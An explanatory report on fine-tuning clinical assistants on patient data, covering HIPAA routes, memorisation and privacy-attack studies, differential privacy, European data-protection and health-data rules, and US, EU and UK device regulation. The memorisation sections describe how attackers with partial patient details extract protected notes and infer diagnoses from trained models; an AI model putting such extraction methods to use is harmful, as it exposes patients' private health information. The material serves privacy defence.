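As the clinic's assistant answers patients, it accumulates thousands of drafts, each stored next to the version a nurse corrected and sent. A developer could use these pairs to fine-tune a model, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples so that it does one job better. Unlike sending a prompt, training changes the model's parameters. If a record leaves traces in the parameters, deleting the record later won't remove those traces.

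### Four uses of the same drafts

Suppose the clinic has 40,000 of these corrected drafts. Contracts often cover every possible use of them with one phrase, such as "improving the services", but HIPAA's rules depend on the use.

| Use | Who benefits | Likely route under HIPAA | Usual position under a BAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a new version of the assistant | The clinic | Health care operations | Allowed if testing is part of the service |
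| Fine-tuning a model only the clinic uses | The clinic | Health care operations | Allowed if the contract provides for it |
| Improving the software company's product for all customers | Mainly the company | De-identified data or patients' authorisation | Forbidden, unless the company may de-identify the data |
| Training a general model | The model provider and its users | De-identified data, authorisation or research | Forbidden |

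Health care operations include assessing and improving the quality of care, provided the main purpose isn't to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. A clinic that checks whether its assistant misses drug interactions is probably within that limit. If the main purpose is to publish findings for other hospitals, the work is research, and the clinic needs one of these routes:

- Each patient signs an authorisation. This is realistic for a few hundred patients but hardly for 40,000 messages.
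- A review board waives authorisation. It must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the PHI.
- The clinic shares a limited data set, which omits names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes. The recipient signs a data use agreement and promises not to identify anyone. The data is still PHI, and the clinic still has to remove names from free text.

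De-identified data needs none of these, but a software company may de-identify a clinic's PHI only if its BAA with the clinic allows it. Morgan Lewis warns that many BAAs with AI companies now include this permission. A clinic that signs one without noticing the permission may have agreed to the third use in the table. If a developer pays for identifiable records, HIPAA generally requires every patient's authorisation, unless the records are for research and the price covers only the cost of preparing and sending them.

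The law firm also advises hospitals to avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model stays in a closed environment built by or for the hospital. The experiments below suggest this advice is sensible.

### How a model memorises a patient

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of its training text. When it trains on patient records, it mostly learns patterns that hold for many patients. But it may also memorise passages that are repeated or very unusual, meaning that its parameters encode them so closely that the right prompt can make it reproduce them word for word.

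A model can guess correctly about a patient without having memorised their record. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records. Given a very low count of one type of immune cell, it predicted HIV in more than 30% of the continuations it generated, but a doctor might suspect HIV from the same count. Given little about a 48-year-old except a history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which is more suspicious but still not proof of memorisation. A better check compares the model's predictions for patients whose records were in the training data with its predictions for similar patients whose records weren't.

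### What an attacker can recover from notes

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices, with names left in. A review board had waived the consent requirement. They then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note.

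The table shows how well the notes separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker knew | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
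| The same, plus the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The third row is alarming because a relative who sees an appointment reminder may know all the details it lists. Given those details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens (about 20 words) copied from the patient's real notes. For similar patients outside the training data, the scores were about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV, so most of the leak came from training.

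When the model indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but about half of the tested patients had had one. If only about 8% had, as in the training data, the same error rates would make it right roughly 80% of the time. The researchers also trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and they tested it before the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A finished assistant might leak less, though they note that it might also answer direct requests more readily.

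Counting word-for-word copying can overstate the privacy risk. In the third row's test, 36% of the copied text was standard wording such as "negative for chest pain", which reveals little about anyone.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. This was a smaller project, closer to what a hospital might try. The model's first suggestion was right for 54.8% of test patients, up from 48.6%. But when the researchers gave it the beginnings of the training records, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information across 10,000 responses: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

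That attacker must already have part of the record, which makes the attack less realistic than one based on an appointment reminder. The leak could still matter if someone held a single page of a longer record. In 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the originals, reviewers also found 30 pieces of PHI that the automatic detector had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use and family relationships. Redacting the records before training would therefore have left some of this information in.

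### Models that leaked much less

Tests on coded, de-identified records have been more reassuring. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that age alone did not lead their model to reveal sensitive diagnoses, and they couldn't reliably tell which patients' records it was trained on.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the coded records of 228,508 patients. They gave the model just enough of a patient's history to single that patient out, then checked whether it would reveal a depression diagnosis. At the best point in training, it did so in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it.

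The researchers also trained a second copy of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of each patient's record. Nothing about a patient's health could predict the label, so the model could only learn it by memorising the record. It scored 0.549 at predicting the labels of patients it had trained on, where 0.5 is chance. A copy deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which shows that the test can detect memorisation. A small clinic could face the same problem, because a model may train on its few thousand records many times.

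It isn't clear why the family-practice model leaked so much more. That model had 9 billion parameters and was trained on free text with names attached, while Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 50 million and was trained only on codes. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each difference mattered.

### Which patients are most exposed

A low average privacy risk can hide a few patients at serious risk. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a patient's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. As *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) points out, if the model was trained only on cancer patients, finding that a patient's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

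Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured this risk patient by patient. They used seven large datasets that included medical images, heart tracings and health records, according to Nature Asia. The number of patients for whom the attack usually succeeded rose substantially with model size. Patients from under-represented groups, whether by disease, race, insurance, sex or type of scan, were disproportionately exposed. For some patients, the attack worked almost every time, and *Leak It* (2026) notes that part of a record was sometimes enough. The study's models classified records instead of writing text, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would reveal the same patients.

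The records of elderly patients and patients with rare conditions deserve particular care, because if a model memorises something about such a patient, it is easier to work out who that is. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran separate tests for patients over 85 and for patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the data.

Training on patient records can also affect patients when no one attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifted a model's predictions on the same patient's later records, including some where the patient's health had changed. A model could then miss a new illness because it had partly learned to recognise the patient rather than the disease. A hospital should test for this separately by comparing results for new patients with results for patients whose earlier records were in the training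 data.

### Whether a trained model is personal data in Europe

If a model can reproduce a patient's notes, the model file itself might count as personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, did not adopt that position as a general rule.

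Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or that ordinary queries could produce such data, even by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

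The family-practice model would surely fail. Stibbe and colleagues' model has a better case. However, an authority that had read Knolle and colleagues would want to see results for the most exposed patients as well as the average result.

The opinion also considers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, a hospital should make an appropriate check of how the developer obtained that data before deploying the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, so hospitals have reason to ask for evidence.

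The EDPB left out the special rules on health data, under which a developer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. The exception for providing care fits badly when a company is building a product for other customers. Under the 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, so a company might argue that a model is personal data only for the hospital that has the matching records. No court ruling described here settles that argument.

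### What a deletion request can reach

If a German patient asks her clinic to erase messages it has used for fine-tuning, the clinic must remove them from the training set unless an exception applies, such as the one for research that erasure would seriously impair. If the model is anonymous, the clinic doesn't have to do anything more. Otherwise, her request may also cover the model, and no one can simply look up her data in the parameters and delete it.

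Further training on other material doesn't reliably remove memorised data from a model. Li and colleagues took a model that had memorised medical guidelines and fine-tuned it on exam questions. With the longest prompts, 87% of the memorised passages that either the original or the fine-tuned model produced came from both. Filtering a model's answers hides the data but leaves it in the model. Researchers are working on ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is hard to prove that no untested prompt would bring the data back.

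The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the patient's records. This is practical for a small fine-tuned model. In one experiment, fine-tuning a small model on 44,778 hospital notes took about three hours. The clinic could keep a list of the patients whose records were used for each version and retrain every few months. Retraining a large general model for one patient would be far too expensive, which is a good reason to keep her records out of it.

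American companies may also have to destroy models. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW International settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without parental consent. A business associate agreement should also specify what happens to a fine-tuned model when the contract ends. If the model can reproduce protected health information (PHI), the safest course is to treat the model file as PHI and delete it with the rest.

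### Removing repetition and stopping early

Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so a single sentence about an abortion may appear in ten notes. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. De-duplication removes these repeats before training. It takes little effort, but it can remove a sign that a problem has persisted, and it doesn't protect a striking passage that appears only once.

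Developers should also stop training once results on new patients stop improving. In the Yale experiment, a second model's accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data. Three more passes lowered accuracy and raised the share of copied text from 7.5% to 11.6%. Stopping at the peak does not reduce accuracy, but memorisation had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass.

### Differential privacy

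Differential privacy is the only method here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If both were 0, including a record would make no difference, and the model could learn nothing from the data. At ε = 2, including the record can make an outcome up to about 7 times as likely, and at ε = 6, up to about 400 times. These are worst-case limits, and real leaks are usually much smaller.

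The usual method of differentially private training caps how far each training example can move the parameters, then adds random noise. The resulting privacy guarantee covers one example at a time. If each note is an example, the guarantee is much weaker for a patient with five notes. The bound on privacy loss, ε, might be 6 for a single note but as high as 30 for the patient. A hospital should therefore ask whether a quoted ε applies to a note or to a patient.

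The noise that protects privacy reduces accuracy. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained small models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong codes, and the private methods scored much lower.

| Private method | Score at ε = 2 | Score at ε = 6 | Training time |
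|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise while training the small model | 0.26 | 0.30 | 5 to 10 hours |
| Training larger private models, then having the small one imitate them | 0.22 | 0.33 | 38 to 49 hours |
| Training on invented notes from a private model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 14 to 15 hours |

Even the best private model lost over a third of the score, while membership attacks fell to chance, from 0.57 without privacy protection. The average privacy gain seems small for that loss, since 0.57 is already close to chance. However, Knolle and colleagues' results suggest that a few patients could be at far greater risk than the average implies.

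The performance lost to private training depends on the task. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a medical chatbot's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) was 37.3 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 20.0 and private training cut it to between 24.3 and 25.3, so the private versions kept most of the improvement.

Fine-tuning itself sometimes reduces accuracy more than adding privacy protection does. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a very small Qwen model answered 57% of clinical knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning on medical text, 27% after ordinary fine-tuning and 22% after private fine-tuning. A clinic that tested only the two fine-tuned versions would have blamed privacy protection for a loss that came mostly from fine-tuning.

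### Synthetic records and federated training

Synthetic records are generated by a model trained on real ones. They are easy to share, but they are safe only if the model hasn't memorised real patients' records. Making the model differentially private addresses this risk but makes the synthetic records much less useful, as the last row of the table shows. *SynBench* (2025) found a similar pattern on a medical dataset, where a classifier scored 71.7 when trained on real text, 65.3 on ordinary synthetic text and at most 27.6 on differentially private synthetic text.

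Federated training lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own machines and sends the parameter changes to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the new version. The original records stay at each hospital, but the changes can reveal something about them, and the finished model can memorise patient data, as any other model can. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* describes one method that adds differential privacy for this reason. The hospitals then have to accept the noise this adds, as well as the work of running matching systems at every site.

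### Retrieval in place of fine-tuning

Retrieval avoids most of these problems for the clinic's assistant. The patient's record stays in a database, where staff can delete an entry, and the model's parameters don't change.

Retrieval may miss a passage, and a model can't use it to learn what thousands of earlier patients had in common. Learning those patterns produced the six-point gain at Yale, but a clinic that mainly wants replies in its own tone doesn't need them. It can put a few example replies to fictional patients in the prompt and keep its real drafts for testing.

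### The European Health Data Space

Developers who need many real patient records will have a new way to get access to them in Europe. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for "secondary use", meaning purposes other than the patient's own care. These include training and testing AI systems for health, but the regulation prohibits uses such as advertising and setting insurance premiums.

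A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Patients don't have to consent but can opt out (de Barros, 2024, *The European Health Data Space*). Applicants must be established in the European Economic Area, in a country that offers Europeans similar access, or in a country that has joined the shared network (KEI, 2026). An American company with no European establishment may therefore have to wait until the United States qualifies.

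The developer won't receive a copy of the records. It will work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that admits only authorised users and records what they do. The main steps are:

- by March 2027, the European Commission should adopt the detailed rules, including permit templates and security requirements for these environments;
- from March 2029, secondary use begins for most kinds of data, including electronic health records;
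- from March 2031, it extends to further kinds, such as genetic data;
- from March 2034, countries outside the EU can apply to join the network.

The Commission published draft technical rules for the HealthData@EU network on September 1, 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). TEHDAS2, a European project preparing for the new system, has published specifications for the secure environments. But participants at a workshop reported by TEHDAS2 (2026) still listed strengthening those environments among their priorities.

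Users may take only anonymous data out of the environment. A table of averages will usually qualify, but a trained model may not, because under the EDPB's opinion it could still contain personal data. Before asking to take a model out, a developer should plan to test it inside the environment for memorisation of patient records, including those of the most unusual patients as well as average ones. A model that fails these tests has to stay inside, so clinics cannot use it to answer patients.

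## When an assistant counts as a medical device

An assistant that follows every privacy rule can still be illegal to sell if it is a medical device without the regulatory authorisation it needs. HIPAA applies based on who holds the data, but device law applies based on what the software is for, so the same language model can be an office tool in one product and part of a medical device in another.

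### Intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, infers a product's intended use, such as diagnosis or treatment, from its design and from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements. If the clinic's software company advertises that its assistant catches dangerous drug combinations, a disclaimer in the terms of service will do little to change the intended use the FDA infers.

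Model providers mostly stay outside these rules. The FDA observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that companies generally don't intend foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks) for use as devices. The company that builds a medical product on such a model has to satisfy the FDA. The agency also noted that it can be hard to confirm the limits of a product's intended use when its possible outputs are so varied. For example, a portal assistant sold for appointment questions will probably give an opinion on ibuprofen if a patient asks. A developer who wants to avoid device law should block such questions in the software, because simply not advertising that use may not be enough.

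### The four conditions for decision support

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician decide on diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, decision support is not a device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

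1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
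4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Under the old guidance, the third condition required a list of options, so a product that gave only one answer was a device even if every alternative was worse. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. "Avoid ibuprofen" might qualify for a patient who is 22 weeks pregnant and once had a bleeding ulcer. Because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce the law, it could reverse this policy without Congress.

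The conditions lead to three design choices for the clinic's assistant. First, it sends its recommendations to a nurse or doctor and can't send them to the patient by itself.

Second, the assistant doesn't interpret images or signals. If a patient uploads a photograph of a rash, the portal can show it to the nurse, but a model that identifies the rash fails the first condition. A single potassium result from the record is ordinary medical information, but the FDA treats a stream of repeated readings, such as those from a continuous glucose monitor, as a pattern.

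The third is that the draft shows its reasons in a form the nurse can check. A useful display would show that the patient is 22 weeks pregnant, takes sertraline and had a bleeding ulcer in 2020, with links to each entry in the record and to the relevant drug warning. It would also list what the software searched for and didn't find, such as recent kidney tests. The model's account of its reasoning is a weaker basis for review, because it can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer.

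Nurses also need time to check the drafts. If the software company promises that one nurse can approve 200 an hour, each draft gets 18 seconds, and the company will struggle to argue that it doesn't intend nurses to rely on the drafts. For the same reason, software for emergencies that leave no time for review is likely to fail the fourth condition.

### Five versions of the portal assistant

The table shows where five versions of the assistant would probably fall in the United States.

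| Version | What it does | Probable US status |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Books a visit about back pain | Not a device, because Congress excluded administrative software |
| Summarising | Gives the nurse a summary of the record | Usually not a device, if it only organises what the record contains |
| Suggesting | Tells the nurse to advise against ibuprofen, with reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
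| Advising the patient | Tells the patient directly not to take ibuprofen | Probably a device, because the user isn't a professional |
| Ordering treatment | Prescribes another painkiller | Almost certainly a device |

The boundary around the second version is less clear than it looks, because any summary leaves things out, and one that puts "high bleeding risk" at the top is already partly a recommendation. The developer should design such a summary to meet the four conditions, as for the third version.

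The fourth version might use the same model, prompt and record extracts as the third, but its legal position is different because nobody qualified reads the answer first. General information, such as the official ibuprofen leaflet, carries much less legal risk than advice based on this patient's ulcer. The FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce device requirements for low-risk patient tools, but it is unlikely to do so for advice that could lead to internal bleeding.

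Many companies have so far stayed in the first three rows. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told it that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A few companies are testing riskier uses in an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets them launch without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

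### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices, with 26 questions for the public. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and, years later, to the main guidance.

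The paper proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is what the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four levels. For the portal assistant they might look like this:

- **Non-directive:** it shows what the record and the leaflet say about ibuprofen.
- **Action-directing:** it tells someone to avoid ibuprofen.
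- **Action-taking under supervision:** it prepares a prescription that a doctor must approve.
- **Fully autonomous:** it issues the prescription.

The axes measure a device's risk, but they don't determine whether a product counts as a device. Covington considers this a serious gap, since many developers need to know that first. The paper also doesn't explain how much testing each combination of the two axes would require, or how the combinations fit the FDA's existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices.

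Before launch, the FDA might assess a product's competency, an idea it takes from the way doctors sit examinations and then practise under supervision. The usual approach is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. As the paper acknowledges in a passage that Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes, the range may be too large for that with generative AI. The alternative has two parts:

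1. **Benchmarking.** The company runs reusable tests of medical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour.
2. **Clinical confirmation.** The company checks how the product performs with real inputs or users. One method is shadow deployment, in which the clinic's assistant would draft replies that nobody sends while nurses answer patients as usual, and reviewers compare the two.

The FDA would evaluate the finished product, including its prompts and retrieval. This is sensible, because even a model trained on accurate information about ibuprofen's bleeding risk will give bad advice if retrieval misses the record of a patient's ulcer. But Lenz points out that the paper never explains how a company should decide whether results are good enough when the same question can produce many different answers.

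After launch, companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The paper also proposes confidential files called foundation model device master files. A model provider could give the FDA information about its model in such a file, and a device company could, with the provider's permission, refer to the file in its own application. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that a similar arrangement lets a maker of gel capsules show its formula to the FDA without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsules. The files would be voluntary, so a provider that earns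 little from medical products might not submit one.

The FDA has no separate scheme for agents, which plan and carry out several steps with outside tools, and it asks whether they need extra checks. It notes that some agents may not be devices. For example, an assistant that books, moves and cancels appointments without supervision is quite autonomous, but its work is administrative.

### Where the comments disagree

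The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Much of the disagreement is over who should answer for errors. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is strong for the model's general medical knowledge, but weaker where a hospital has changed the prompt or connected an incomplete record, because the maker may not know about it.

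Commenters also have to consider whether tools for patients are inherently riskier. The FDA's paper suggests that these tools may need stronger controls because patients are less able to spot mistakes, according to *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It contrasts a tool that collects points to discuss at a future visit with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The FDA and the Chamber could both accept that distinction, which would put direct advice about ibuprofen on the riskier side.

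The Chamber likes the two axes but wants clearer boundaries with worked examples. It agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, but says companies also need to know what would make it less directive. It fears that sharp categories would tempt companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk. It also dislikes the word "competency", which could imply that software has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of particular tasks.

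Some patient advocates want the FDA to go much further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. Because the current law is based on intended use, that would be hard to reconcile with it and might well need an act of Congress.

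### Loosening review in stages

Utah is already letting software take the last step in the table. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians' involvement falls in stages:

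1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The number of patients in each stage limits how much it can establish about the AI's error rate. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 patients, that chance is about 5% when *p* is 3%, so a first stage with no serious errors is still compatible with a serious error in about one patient in 33. After 500 patients without a serious error, the corresponding limit is about 0.6%, or 60 patients in 10,000.

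That might be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes cause irritation, but not for blood thinners. The weekly sample is weaker evidence about new problems. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and a fault affected 1% of patients, the sample would miss it in about four weeks out of five.

Utah has already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A state can relax its own prescribing rules for such pilots, but it can't waive federal device law.

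### When the provider changes the model

If the model provider replaces the model after a physician has checked 500 prescriptions, those checks provide little evidence about how the new version will perform. The clinic's portal assistant has the same problem if it runs on a hosted model, whether or not it is a medical device.

Developers can reduce the problem through version pinning, which means asking the provider for one dated version of a model. Some model names are aliases that point to whatever version is newest, so a developer who uses one may get a different model overnight. A cautious procedure would be:

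1. Request a dated version and record which version produced each answer.
2. Keep a fixed set of test questions about fictional patients, and run it on a schedule and before every change to the model, prompt or retrieval.
3. When the provider announces a replacement, run both versions on the same questions and have clinicians compare the answers that differ.
4. Let the new version draft in the background for a few weeks before nurses see its work.
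5. Keep the old version available for as long as the provider allows.

Repeated testing matters even when the model's name stays the same, because the provider may change its safety filters, and some filters send questions to an older model. The FDA asks in its paper how device companies can detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contract terms and technical controls as possible answers.

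Pinning a model version only delays the change, because providers retire old versions. Anthropic's policy has promised at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The FDA's review target for a common type of device application is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. A company that first hears of a retirement 60 days ahead could lose its authorised model before the FDA has reviewed the replacement. Companies should negotiate longer notice before they apply for authorisation.

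A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a company expects to make to its device, the tests each change must pass and the effect on risk. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company may make those changes without a new application. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington, several years before Congress authorised them.

The plan works well for a change the company controls, such as retraining a classifier on new data. Writing one for a language model that doesn't exist yet is harder. The plan could require the next model to match the old one on 2,000 test cases, but the new model might still behave differently in ways that no test covers. US quality rules have a related gap. Lenz notes that they require new verification when the design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct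 change.

### Disclosure in certified record systems

Many clinics get AI from the company that makes their record system. Since January 2025, federal rules have required some of those companies to disclose facts about the AI, but the requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

The duty came from HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs a certification programme for record systems. If certified software offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, the software's developer had to provide 31 "source attributes", including who funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General compared the resulting "model card" to a nutrition label. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final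 Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, language models used to support decisions probably fell under the rule if the record system's developer supplied them. The rule would not have covered an assistant that the clinic bought elsewhere.

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalised HTI-5, a rule that removes both the 31 attributes and the risk-management duty. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* shows that the agency had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It cut 14 but kept its plan to abolish the model card.

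Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

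ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse answering a message has no time to study a model's training data. But the FDA, which ONC refers to, doesn't review decision support that meets the four conditions, because it isn't a device. Now ONC doesn't require disclosure for it either. HTI-5 therefore weakens the evidence a hospital can get about the very tools that depend on clinicians to catch mistakes.

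A hospital can still put the 31 attributes in its purchase contract and require an update with each new model version. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a four-doctor practice may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

It should also record how often staff overrule the software. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. For the portal assistant, the equivalent figure would be the share of drafts in which nurses changed the medical advice.

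### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

EU law also starts from intended use, but it doesn't exempt decision support that a clinician can check. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU Court of Justice considered software that helped doctors prescribe by detecting drug interactions, excessive doses and reasons not to use a medicine. The court held that such software can be a medical device even though it doesn't act on the body. The version of the portal assistant that warns a nurse about ibuprofen does much the same, so it would probably be a device in Germany even if it is not one in the United States.

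Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the class of software that counts as a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software whose advice could cause an ulcer to bleed might well be in class IIb. From class IIa upwards, an independent "notified body" must assess the device before it is sold. Scheduling isn't a medical purpose, and simple search or storage of records usually isn't either.

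The device's class also determines whether the EU's AI Act treats it as high-risk, which it does when an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body. Two of the resulting duties directly affect the design:

- **Logging.** The system must automatically record events so that people can trace faults and monitor its operation. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, subject to the other retention rules covered earlier.
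- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too readily, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

The second duty requires more than an "approve" button. The nurse also needs the sources, training to recognize typical errors, and the authority to reject a draft without falling behind on a quota.

Under the AI Act, these duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to August 2, 2028, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Systems that triage emergency patients are high-risk under a separate list, with a new date of December 2, 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed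 relaxing Rule 11 and removing medical devices from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Companies with long development schedules have reason to follow that proposal closely.

European developers have one advantage when they build on hosted models, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give them documentation, whereas the FDA's proposed files would be voluntary. For systems that keep learning after launch, the Act also allows changes that the developer specified in its original assessment, much as an American change control plan does.

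### Britain

Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older EU law. Under them, much decision-support software falls in class I, the lowest-risk class, so its maker can certify it without an outside assessment. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it plans to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have also had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.

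Britain is stricter about summaries than the United States. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, whereas plain transcription may not be. A company that sells its summarising assistant as ordinary software in the United States may therefore have to register it as a device before an NHS clinic can use it.

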